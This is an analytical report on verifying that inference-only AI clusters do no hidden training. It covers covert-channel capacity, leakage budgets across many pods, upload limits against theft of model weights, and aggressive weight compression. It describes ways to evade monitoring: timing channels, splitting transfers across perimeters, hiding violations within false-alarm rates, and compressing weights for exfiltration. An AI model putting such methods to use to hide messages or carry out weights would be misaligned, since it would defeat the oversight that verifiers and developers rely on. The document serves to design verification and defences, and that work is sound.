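# How much covert bandwidth hidden training in an inference-only AI cluster would need

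## Inference-only clusters and what a hidden training effort would have to move

An inference-only cluster is a declared group of AI chips whose owner may run approved models for users but may not train models. Several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on such clusters because they would let people keep using existing AI systems while governments hold back the development of more powerful ones. The same chips can both run and train models, so an owner could break the rule without changing the hardware. But hidden training is useful to the owner only if something leaves the cluster: a finished model, a change to a model, a body of data, the result of an experiment, or an idea. A large model contains about ten billion times as much data as a one-sentence idea, so a check that stops the model from leaving may not stop the idea.

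### Training, inference and the parts of a cluster

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some models have a trillion or more. During inference the weights stay fixed. The chips take in a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), use the weights to calculate one further token, and repeat the calculation with each new token added until the answer is complete. This requires very little traffic to and from the user. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, 17 bits can identify any token, so a thousand-token answer takes up about two kilobytes.

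Training changes the weights. In each step the chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how far its outputs miss the target, and compute a gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the error. The gradient has one entry for every weight. At one byte per number, the weights of a trillion-weight model take up a terabyte, and so does the gradient. A terabyte is roughly as much data as 500 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. The chips apply the changes, and the next step starts from the new weights. The operators periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which they can resume training or begin serving users.

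Developers usually start by training a model to predict a very large body of text, which they call pre-training. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores each one, and a training step makes the better ones more likely in future. Producing a rollout is ordinary inference, and only the update that follows is training. An inference-only rule therefore forbids the update but not the rollouts, so a cluster could comply and still produce rollouts for chips elsewhere that compute the updates.

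A big cluster holds many thousands of chips. Each rack contains dozens of them, joined by very fast links, and a pod is a single rack or small group of racks that serves a model as one unit. Each rack connects to two networks. The faster one links the racks to each other and carries gradients during training. The slower one links them to the outside and carries prompts in, answers out and, occasionally, model weights in. Verification proposals call for monitoring all traffic that crosses a perimeter around a rack, a pod or a building, both entering (ingress) and leaving (egress).

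Limiting bandwidth could help inspectors check the rule because gradients are much larger than tokens. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gave the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else, fast enough for tokens but too slow for gradients. They thought that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough to build this. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not need to see the owner's code.

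### Why an agreement might allow inference and forbid training

Training produces more capable models, while inference lets people use existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement, builds on this difference by proposing a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research but keep current, beneficial applications available. Switching the chips off would be easier to verify, but it would end the medical, commercial and scientific uses that give governments a reason to keep the clusters running.

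The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes an inference-only stage in its 2026 "Plan A", which is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the plan, the subject of the scenario *AI 2040*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The world then pauses new training runs, probably using inference-only verification. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that require frontier companies to disclose their algorithms to one another. The inference-only stage is therefore temporary, but it could last long enough for even a slow covert channel to move more data than its bandwidth alone would suggest.

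Researchers had already been working on how to check such rules. Scher and Thiergart set out to verify that known chips are not part of a training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation. An inference-only rule is stricter, since it forbids smaller runs too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divided the work between checking that the declared uses of chips are what the owner claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. They described six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judged that the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research on them has advanced a good deal.

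Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reached a similar view by different reasoning. They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. A bandwidth cap hinders training only to the extent that slow links make it less efficient, so if this assumption holds, verification would have to rely more on other checks.

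There is some disagreement about how much a verifier needs to know. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from scientific advisers, lists the division of computing resources between training and inference among the things that states can verify today or in the near future. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects this overall split to be too coarse to expose a covert project. Cankaya's view seems stronger when the suspect is a state, because the overall split can look right while a small part of the cluster does something else.

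In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). At Shenzhen in November, President Trump opposed global AI rules while President Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). None of these steps restricts training.

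### Provers, verifiers and undeclared compute

In this literature, the prover owns the cluster and claims to obey the rule, and the verifier checks that claim. Harack and colleagues note that two states that sign an agreement may each hold both roles, demonstrating their own compliance while checking the other's. Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government colluding with all of its domestic companies, and the verifier is an equally capable state that would like to steal the prover's weights, code and training data.

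A prover who fears theft will not let the verifier read the traffic directly. In Cankaya's design, devices on the cables record the traffic and give the verifier only hashes, short fingerprints that commit the prover to a record without revealing it. The verifier later picks records at random, and the prover must reveal them inside a secure facility that reports only what the two sides agreed in advance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also proposes collecting evidence of everything that crosses a cluster's perimeter, and leaves it to others to decide which workloads an agreement should allow.

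Neither proposal deals with undeclared compute, meaning AI chips the verifier does not know about. In a reply to readers of the online draft of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya called this a very important problem whose solutions look more political than technical. It is very uncertain how many such chips there would be. Plan A estimates that governments might keep the unmonitored share of the world's computing power as low as 0.1%, but that is the optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval.

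At that optimistic figure, declared clusters would have about a thousand times as much computing power as the undeclared chips. A prover who could secretly use a tenth of the declared chips for training would have about a hundred times the computing power of the undeclared ones, and an inference-only check has to remove that temptation. A check that slows hidden training in declared clusters by a factor of about a thousand is therefore probably good enough. Beyond that, the undeclared chips are the larger worry, and tightening the check much further gains little. If 1% of the world's computing power were undeclared, a factor of about a hundred would be enough. Undeclared chips also make leaked weights more useful, because whoever has the weights can run them there.

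### Why one detection is enough

Computer security normally favours the attacker. The defender has to block every attempt, while the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Cankaya argues that an arms-control setting reverses this, because a state that cheats on an agreement wants to go on enjoying the other side's restraint and so has to stay hidden. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell gave the name "covert adversary" to a party that cheats only where the chance of exposure is low. As Cankaya states the condition, the verifier deters such a party when

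probability of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

If a prover would lose ten times as much from being exposed as it would gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. The verifier can reach that level by inspecting only a sample of messages. Suppose each illicit message independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, and the verifier recognises any that it samples. A prover who needs to send *n* such messages escapes detection with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for a hundred messages and below 1% for five thousand. Sampling is therefore strong against large transfers that the prover has to split into many messages, and weak against transfers that need only a few.

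One limit of the argument follows from the inequality. A prover who expects a decisive strategic advantage may value the gain above any penalty, and then no probability of detection deters it. Another limit, which Cankaya concedes, is that a state can build a replica of the monitoring system, practise on it in secret, and then use only the attacks that work reliably, although each real attempt would still have to get past every layer of defence at the same time.

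False alarms are probably the more serious difficulty. A record may fail to match because the prover cheated, but also because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software made a mistake. If both sides grow used to such faults, a prover caught cheating can blame a malfunction. One of the draft's readers added that a prover could keep its violations within the usual error rate and rely on the verifier becoming so used to false alarms that it dismisses anomalies. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the typical errors beforehand and to agree on an escalating investigation that ends by assigning a cause, but does not yet say how that investigation would work. The problem is most serious for detectors that rely on judgement, such as AI agents that screen records for forbidden uses, and much less so for a fixed limit on bytes per second, which restricts traffic whether or not anyone can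 prove intent.

By Cankaya's standard, a good system makes evasion either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Sampling helps catch evasion, and a bandwidth cap helps keep it small. Cankaya leaves open what counts as too small, asking whether a cheater would need several covert training runs to defeat a slowdown, how large those runs would be, and how inference and reinforcement learning count.

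### Material in, coordination during the run, results out

A hidden effort may have to move data across a perimeter at three points, and the amounts are very different.

Before the run, a hidden training effort may need to bring in code, training data and perhaps new weights. The code is small. A trillion tokens of text, at 17 bits each, come to about two terabytes. New weights for a trillion-parameter model add another terabyte, but an effort that starts from an approved model does not need them, because an inference-only cluster already holds the weights of the models it serves.

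During the run, racks that work on the same model have to keep their copies of it synchronized. If each group of chips sends a full one-terabyte gradient at every step, it sends ten petabytes over ten thousand steps. This traffic also has to keep pace with the computation, or chips sit idle waiting for updates. Low-communication training reduces the total by having the groups exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. A run that fits inside a single pod sends no coordination traffic across the pod's perimeter.

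After the training run, some output has to leave the cluster. A full set of weights is a terabyte in this example, and a compressed update to those weights may be far smaller. A data set can be almost any size. The finding that one training method beats another may need only a single bit if the recipient already knows the question. Even a model that stays in the cluster has to send its answers to someone outside. Unlike coordination traffic, results can usually be delayed, so a path too slow for training may still be fast enough to deliver them.

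For each of these, the verifier needs to know how much data the hidden effort must move and what rate remains available to it once caps and checks are in place. That rate is the capacity of the surviving covert channels. Multiplying it by the number of perimeters and the duration gives the leakage budget, which is the total amount of data that could escape. Dividing the amount of data to be moved by the rate gives the transfer time. For illustration, a terabyte crosses a perimeter in about twelve days at one megabyte per second and in about 32 years at one kilobyte per second. At the slower rate, a page of text describing what the experimenters learned takes three seconds to cross.

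## The confinement problem and the capacity of covert channels

The time a hidden effort needs to send out its results depends on the capacity of the channels the verifier has failed to close. Computer scientists have studied these channels since the early 1970s, first to stop programs from leaking their customers' data and later to protect military computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy. Most came to think that closing every channel would make a computer too slow or too expensive to use. Designers therefore estimate how much capacity remains and decide how much they can accept.

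### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The program may do its job correctly and still pass the data to its owner. Wrong answers would give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller.

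Some of Lampson's examples of leaks are obvious. A program with memory can keep the data until its owner next runs it, or write the data to a file that the owner can read. Others are harder to spot. The program can encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program on the same machine can detect the change in speed.

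Lampson sorted these paths into three categories. Storage channels use files and other stored data that one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information but can carry more than they should. Lampson used "covert channels" only for paths that were never intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. The term now usually has a broader meaning, covering any path that a sender deliberately uses against the rules.

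Lampson first required the program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. The alternative was "masking", in which the customer determines everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill from a published formula, and the owner can refuse the job. The operating system has to make the program's load on the machine match what the customer specified, for instance by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk accesses. Because this could be inefficient, Lampson suggested that customers who can accept some leakage limit the capacity of the covert channels instead.

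Proposals for inference-only clusters rely on remedies similar to Lampson's. A memory wipe makes a machine memoryless, recomputation checks that the outputs are those the declared model would give, and a bandwidth cap limits the capacity of covert channels. But Lampson also assumed an operating system that the customer trusts to confine the program. In a cluster, the prover owns the program, the operating system and the chips, and is also the intended recipient of the covert message. The verifier therefore has to put its trusted equipment where the prover's software cannot reach it.

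### Storage channels, timing channels and side channels

In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process changes its use of a shared resource so that another sees a change in response time. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) kept this distinction to match the government's standard but saw no fundamental difference between the two in theory. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) separated them by what the receiver observes. If a process asks for a resource and the reply is either "free" or "busy", with the same delay for both, the channel is a storage channel. If the reply is always "free" but the delay varies, it is a timing channel.

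The same distinction applies to network traffic. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) classifies data hidden in a packet's size or unused parts as a storage channel, and data hidden in the delays between packets as a timing channel. A verifier who records the contents of every packet but not its arrival time would miss the timing channel.

A side channel, in the strict sense, has no cooperating sender. For example, an observer might learn a secret key from the power a chip draws while using it. In a covert channel, the sender wants the message to arrive and can repeat it, add error-correcting codes and choose the signal that is easiest to receive. Measurements of accidental leakage can therefore badly understate what a prover could send on purpose. Writers on AI verification often use "side channel" for both. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*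 (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is mostly about covert channels.

### How to calculate capacity

Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Noise lowers capacity because the sender has to use part of the signal for error correction, but it usually doesn't reduce capacity to zero. Lampson pointed out that if a program has any effect on the system, however small, a suitable code gets the message through.

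For a noiseless channel, one can find the capacity by counting messages. Moskowitz and Miller describe a very simple timing channel, which they credit to Jonathan Millen. A reply that takes one tick (one unit of time) stands for 0, and a reply that takes two ticks stands for 1. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of different messages that last exactly *t* ticks. Each of them ends either in a 0, after a message of *t* − 1 ticks, or in a 1, after a message of *t* − 2 ticks. So

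*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2).

There is one possible message of one tick, and there are two of two ticks, three of three, five of four and eight of five. These are the Fibonacci numbers, and by twenty ticks there are 10,946 messages. In the long run the count grows by a constant factor *x* with each tick. Putting *xᵗ* into the equation gives *x*² = *x* + 1, and the positive solution is *x* = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. Choosing one message out of *N* conveys log₂ *N* bits, so the capacity is

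*C* = lim log₂ *N*(*t*) / *t* = log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bit per tick.

A sender who used the two symbols equally often would send one bit every 1.5 ticks on average, or 0.67 bits per tick. Using the short symbol about 62% of the time raises the rate to the channel's capacity of about 0.69 bits per tick. That is about 690 bits per second if a tick lasts a millisecond, but only 0.69 bits per second if the verifier can force each tick to last a second.

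Gligor applied this counting method to a personal computer of the time. A channel that depended on whether a system table was full had a capacity of about 48 bits per second, while one that depended on whether a directory was empty had about half a bit per second. These figures are for a machine running nothing else. Other programs can cut the rate by up to about 75%, but Gligor advised against relying on this because the load varies. Similarly, a verifier should allow only for noise that the prover cannot turn off.

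For continuous signals such as radio or sound, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives the capacity:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

- *C* is the capacity in bits per second.
- *B* is the bandwidth, meaning the width of the range of frequencies available to the signal, in hertz.
- *S* is the average power of the signal where the receiver picks it up.
- *N* is the average power of the noise in the same range of frequencies.

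With 1,000 hertz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise, the capacity is 1,000 bits per second. With a signal a hundred times weaker than the noise, it is about 14. Because of the logarithm, a defender reduces capacity proportionally less by weakening a strong signal than by weakening a faint one. Weakening a signal from a million times the noise to a thousand times the noise only halves the capacity, from about 20,000 bits per second to 10,000. Once the signal is well below the noise, a further thousandfold reduction cuts the capacity by nearly the same factor. By MIRI's calculation, holding a gigahertz of bandwidth to one kilobit per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal (about 62 decibels).

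Bandwidth is only one of the quantities that determine capacity in this formula. Moskowitz and Kang objected to calling the capacity itself "bandwidth", which was common in security standards. People still use the word this way in networking, where a bandwidth cap is a limit on bits or bytes per second.

### The rates that US standards accepted

The US Defense Department first published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in 1983, and adopted it with a few changes as a standard in 1985. The developers of systems in its higher security classes had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. A separate guideline in the same volume gave three thresholds:

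- More than 100 bits per second counted as high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the department thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device could print.
- Less than 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings.
- Wherever possible, a system was to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bit per second.

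Ten years later, Gligor summarised this guideline as advice to eliminate channels above 0.1 bit per second wherever possible, although the original guideline was only to be able to audit them. Gligor also found that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. They were based on a general judgement that tighter limits would slow computers down and that most users could accept 1 bit per second.

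The Defense Department accepted a rate above zero mainly because countermeasures slow the system for legitimate users, some much more than others. Gligor reported that giving programs only a blurred clock slowed one system by 5 to 6%, and that assigning identification numbers at random had almost no effect on performance. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a much larger slowdown, in a database where an update went through only if every user with a copy agreed. One user could therefore signal to another by agreeing or refusing. The system could obscure this signal by making users refuse at random. With 15 users, raising each one's chance of refusing from 10% to 30% cuts the capacity from about 0.15 to 0.005 bit per tick, but it also lengthens an honest user's wait for a successful update from five ticks to about 210.

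Moskowitz and Kang concluded that practical high-assurance systems can never be completely free of covert channels. In a later technical note, DST Group, a research arm of Australia's defence department, accepted this with the qualification that eliminating every channel is possible, but only at significant operational cost.

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, disagreed, suggesting that the Orange Book's tolerance of low-rate channels might be only a concession to the "sorry state of the art". They wanted designers to avoid covert channels altogether by giving each level of secrecy its own processors. But people would then have to carry out by hand some critical steps in moving information to a lower level of secrecy, which would hardly work for an inference cluster that sends answers to outside users all day. Their criticism of the thresholds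 is still good, because a low rate delays a short message but doesn't stop it.

The tolerable rate for a covert channel depends on what the sender has to move. Gligor illustrated this with two systems. One processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak no more than 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and auditors would probably notice a channel that ran long enough to leak much of it. Gligor thought this rate would be acceptable, although it is a hundred times what the Orange Book called high. The other system produces 64-bit encryption keys that are valid for eight hours. At 0.1 bit per second, a key leaks in under eleven minutes. To keep a key from leaking before it expires, the limit would have to be about 0.002 bit per second, five million times lower than the rate accepted for the images. An inference-only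 cluster holds both kinds of data, since model weights are much larger than the image collection and the outcome of an experiment can be shorter than the key.

### Messages too short for a rate limit

Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be misleading about short messages. Moskowitz and Kang demonstrated this with a noiseless channel that gets slower each time the sender uses it. The first bit takes one tick, the second two ticks, the third four, and the *n*th takes 2ⁿ⁻¹. Sending *n* bits therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks in total, and the capacity is

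*C* = lim *n* / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0.

Yet the channel delivers four bits in 15 ticks without an error. If a tick is a second, twenty bits take about twelve days. The channel is far too slow for sending model weights, but four bits are enough to tell a colleague which of 16 training methods worked best. Their other example, a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards, also has zero capacity.

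A proposed "small message criterion" would supplement capacity. Under it, the system's designer specifies what leakage is tolerable by the length of the message in bits, how long it takes to get out, and how accurately it arrives. For a ten-bit message, for example, the designer has to decide whether it matters if the transfer takes a second or a week. The proposal does not include recommended values, since these depend on how sensitive the information is.

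A rule for inference-only clusters that is stated only in bits per second leaves gaps. It has to specify the period over which inspectors average the rate, because a limit of one kilobit per second averaged over a day would allow a single burst of 10.8 megabytes. It also has to cover one-time transfers. Carrying a one-terabyte drive out of the building once in a year moves as much data as a channel of about 250 kilobits per second running all year, but a meter on the cables would not detect it. Gligor noted that the usual calculations do not apply to such transient channels, and that these channels become a real threat when the volume is large.

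More fundamentally, no practical rate limit stops a very short message. At 0.002 bit per second, the strictest figure in Gligor's examples, the answer to a yes-or-no question takes a little over eight minutes. Proctor and Neumann considered a channel so noisy that it leaks a millionth of a bit per second, which would still deliver the answer in about twelve days. In their second example, the channel sends a bit about every seventeen minutes and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. The sender can give the receiver 99% confidence in the answer by repeating it for around five hours.

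A verifier can use a rate limit to keep large items inside a cluster, but must protect the shortest results another way, for instance by making the secret experiment hard to run at all. An audit may reveal that someone used a channel, but as Gligor explained, it generally cannot reveal the message, which the sender can encrypt, and some timing channels are impractical to audit.

### The leakage budget

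The table gives the leakage budget (capacity × number of perimeters × duration) for five rates, using decimal units and eight bits per byte.

| Capacity per perimeter | One perimeter, one day | One perimeter, one year | 1,000 perimeters, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 10.8 KB | 3.9 MB | 10.8 MB |
| 1 kb/s | 10.8 MB | 3.9 GB | 10.8 GB |
| 5 kb/s | 54 MB | 19.7 GB | 54 GB |
| 100 KB/s | 8.6 GB | 3.2 TB | 8.6 TB |
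| 10 MB/s | 864 GB | 315 TB | 864 TB |

The Orange Book treated a covert channel of one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. That rate can carry several pages of plain text a day, or a few long books a year.

Leaks from separate perimeters add up. Gligor advised estimating the combined rate of parallel channels by summing their individual rates, although the Orange Book did not call for developers to do so. For AI clusters, MIRI argues for tolerating a few kilobits per second around each rack or pod, because this makes the defences much cheaper than trying to block everything. At 5 kilobits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 51 years to leave through one perimeter. If 1,000 pods each leak at that rate, they release 54 gigabytes a day, and the terabyte is out in under three weeks.

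To keep 1,000 perimeters from releasing a combined terabyte in a year, the verifier would have to limit each one to about 250 bits per second. Over a ten-year agreement, the limit would be about 25 bits per second.

These totals apply only if the pods can split the transfer. They can do this for an approved model, since every pod that serves it holds the same weights and could send a different part of them. It is less clear that they can for a model the prover trains secretly inside one pod, because the other pods would first need a copy. If monitoring between pods is effective, that copy has to pass through the first pod's own leak. Adding perimeters also does little to help the prover send a one-bit message, although each additional perimeter is another place to look for a gap.

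The verifier can reduce the total by putting a second boundary around the whole building. Data that leaks from the pods must then also cross the outer boundary, whose capacity limits the total. Smaller perimeters increase the total. If the verifier divides 1,000 pods of eight racks into 8,000 separate racks, and each rack leaks 5 kilobits per second, the total rises to 432 gigabytes a day. MIRI notes that smaller perimeters let fewer chips communicate with one another unmonitored, but the enclosures also cost more.

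### Confining whole machines

Lampson wanted to confine a program that shares a computer with other programs, which requires finding every path between them. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do this in a system of even moderate complexity. Shared hardware adds to the difficulty because programs on the same machine compete for the processor, the memory and the connections between them. Gligor concluded that covert channels will appear in any system that shares such resources, whatever the operating system does. Proctor and Neumann proposed separate processors for a similar reason. To remove the channels from a shared processor, the designer would have to stop current demand from affecting how it divides its time, memory and internal connections among users, and sharing would then have little advantage over buying several processors.

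If the boundary surrounds a whole machine, the verifier can ignore what happens between programs inside it and only has to deal with what crosses the boundary. AI work suits this approach because it already occupies entire machines, often hundreds at a time, and the traffic between them is fairly regular.

Lee and colleagues built a system of this kind for customers who rent machines in a data centre and do not trust the software that processes their data. A separate small computer on the network connection handles everything the machine sends or receives. It encrypts the outgoing data and transmits packets of fixed size at fixed intervals, filling them with dummy data when the machine has nothing to send. Someone watching the cable therefore sees the same pattern whatever the software does. This applies Lampson's masking to a cable. The system slowed the work only slightly. Adapting two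 versions of the language model Llama 3 to new data took 2.1 to 4.1% longer, and the peak rate of batch inference, in which the model works through a queue of requests, fell by 1.4%.

A verifier could not use this system as is in an inference-only cluster. Lee and colleagues trust the company that runs the data centre and assume that nobody tampers with the hardware, for example by adding a second network connection. In an arms-control setting, the owner is the suspect and may well tamper with the hardware, so the verifier would also have to inspect the machines and enclose them to block radio, sound and other physical channels. Lee and colleagues also assume that whoever decrypts the data is entitled to it. Sending fixed packets at fixed intervals hides nothing from the intended recipient, so if that recipient is working with the prover, the answers can carry a hidden message.

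## Carrying out model weights and weight updates

A full set of model weights is usually too large to send out of a cluster through a slow channel, but an update to a model the recipient already has can be small enough to send in seconds. Most published arguments for bandwidth limits concern full weights, so they may be less reassuring about updates.

### The size of a full model

A model's size in bits is its number of weights times the number of bits per weight. Developers commonly train with 16 bits per weight and serve models with 8 or even 4. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights, takes up 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits and half that at 8. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives 1.34 terabytes as the size of the model's gradient, which has one entry per weight.

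In an example from MIRI, sending a model's 70 billion 8-bit weights (560 billion bits) over a channel of 5 kilobits per second takes about three and a half years. Sending a trillion 8-bit weights at 1 kilobit per second takes about 250 years, by which time the model would be worthless.

These figures are for a single perimeter. If ten pods each hold the model and leak at the same rates, the whole of the smaller model can be carried out in about four months and the larger one in 25 years. With 1,000 pods, the times fall to 31 hours and three months. A large cluster can have that many pods, so a per-pod limit that sounds strict may protect an approved model for only a few days. A model the prover secretly trains inside one pod is still better contained.

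### Upload limits as a defence against theft

The argument from size comes from work on protecting AI companies from theft. Ryan Greenblatt set it out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. An attacker can send out most secrets, such as emails or source code, in seconds, but model weights are too large for that. A company could therefore cap the total data its inference servers send out over a model's working life. If the cap is below the size of the weights, even an attacker with full control of the servers cannot get the model out over the network.

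This works only if the legitimate answers also fit under the cap. Greenblatt assumed that the total outflow of a company's best model would be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself, because if the model were going to generate vastly more tokens than it saw in training, the company would have done better to spend more on training a better one. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per weight, so the number of tokens generated and the number of weights might be roughly similar. Compression would have to close the remaining gap. A weaker model outside the servers can predict much of what the stronger model writes, so the servers need to send only what it fails to predict.

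Greenblatt's example is a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. Uncompressed, at 17 bits per token, this output would be 17 times the size of the weights. At one bit per token it would be the same size as the weights, and at 0.1 bits, Greenblatt's optimistic figure, a tenth of the size. The post reports an experiment with small models that achieved compression to below one bit per token, but describes 0.1 bits as unlikely without further measures. Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply keeping the weights from being taken out unless someone breaks into the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence. It would probably work less well for smaller, widely used models.

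More recent estimates of traffic are less favourable to the defender. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, put OpenAI's text output at about a terabyte a day and the size of a frontier model at about a terabyte. A cap just high enough to serve customers would then delay a thief by one day. They start from a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at two bytes each, count half of them as output and multiply by four for OpenAI. Those inputs actually imply about four terabytes a day, which would reduce the delay to six hours. A reader who started from Google's traffic estimated 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre per day and put the size of the weights in the same range. Rinberg and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations to between 9% and 18% of their size, which would allow a lower cap and could extend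 the one-day delay to between five and ten days.

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, avoided the assumption about total outflow by capping only the data that a filter did not recognize as ordinary model output. If the cap were one gigabyte a day, two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to carry out. This is closer to what a verifier needs than a cap on all traffic, which cannot be very tight. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that inference providers often have to let through hundreds of gigabytes a day. The amount of that traffic that could carry hidden data may be much smaller, depending on how well the verifier can check the outputs.

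Anthropic put a version of the idea into practice when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with what it called preliminary controls on outgoing bandwidth among more than 100 other security measures. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, because a theft would cause unusual bandwidth use that security systems could detect and block. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before being detected. Such a limit can be less strict than Greenblatt's lifetime cap, because it only has to slow the transfer until someone notices and stops it.

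RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities built to protect models against the most capable states. They use strict partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. An inference centre still has to send answers out, so diodes cannot close every outward path. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. A verifier could borrow some of this engineering, but RAND's design is meant to protect the owner's models from outsiders, not to restrain the owner.

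### How far weights compress

Transfer times also depend on how much the sender can compress the weights. Formats for fast serving usually shrink a model by a factor of two to four. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that much stronger compression is possible if the recipient briefly retrains the model afterwards. The paper tested two versions of Qwen2, an open Chinese model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The sizes below are calculated from the nominal number of weights.

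| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 3 GB | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 380 MB | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 220 MB | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 110 MB | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 14 GB | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 2.6 GB | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 2.0 GB | 61.2 |
| | about 1.5 | 1.3 GB | 48.5 |

Compressing the smaller model by a factor of about 14 lowered its score by only 1.6 points, while compressing the larger one by a factor of about 11 lowered its score by 22 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because Brown and colleagues retrained the smaller model on a billion tokens and the larger one on only 50 million. Models with randomly chosen weights scored close to chance after the same retraining, so the compressed weights must have preserved the original models' knowledge.

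Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, might be compressed by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per weight. The compressed model would take up less than a gigabyte, and sending it through a channel of 5 kilobits per second would take about 16 days. But they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. The factor of 14 is better supported, though only for a very small model.

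If a trillion-weight model compressed as well as the smaller Qwen, it would take up about 144 gigabytes. At 5 kilobits per second, sending it would take seven years through one perimeter and under three days through 1,000. Compression therefore weakens a bandwidth limit considerably, though getting the model out of a single pod would still take years. The loss of quality could also matter more to a cheating prover than to a thief. If the hidden training improved the model by only a few points, compression that lost a few points could cancel the improvement.

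Owners can do little to make their weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made compression only 3 to 10% harder. They had more success with a hidden watermark that identifies where and when weights leaked. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. Both defences require an owner who wants to prevent the leak, so a verifier could not rely on either.

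### Updates to an existing model

Training often starts from an existing model, and the recipient then needs only the difference between the old and new weights. If training changes every weight, that difference has as many entries as the model has weights.

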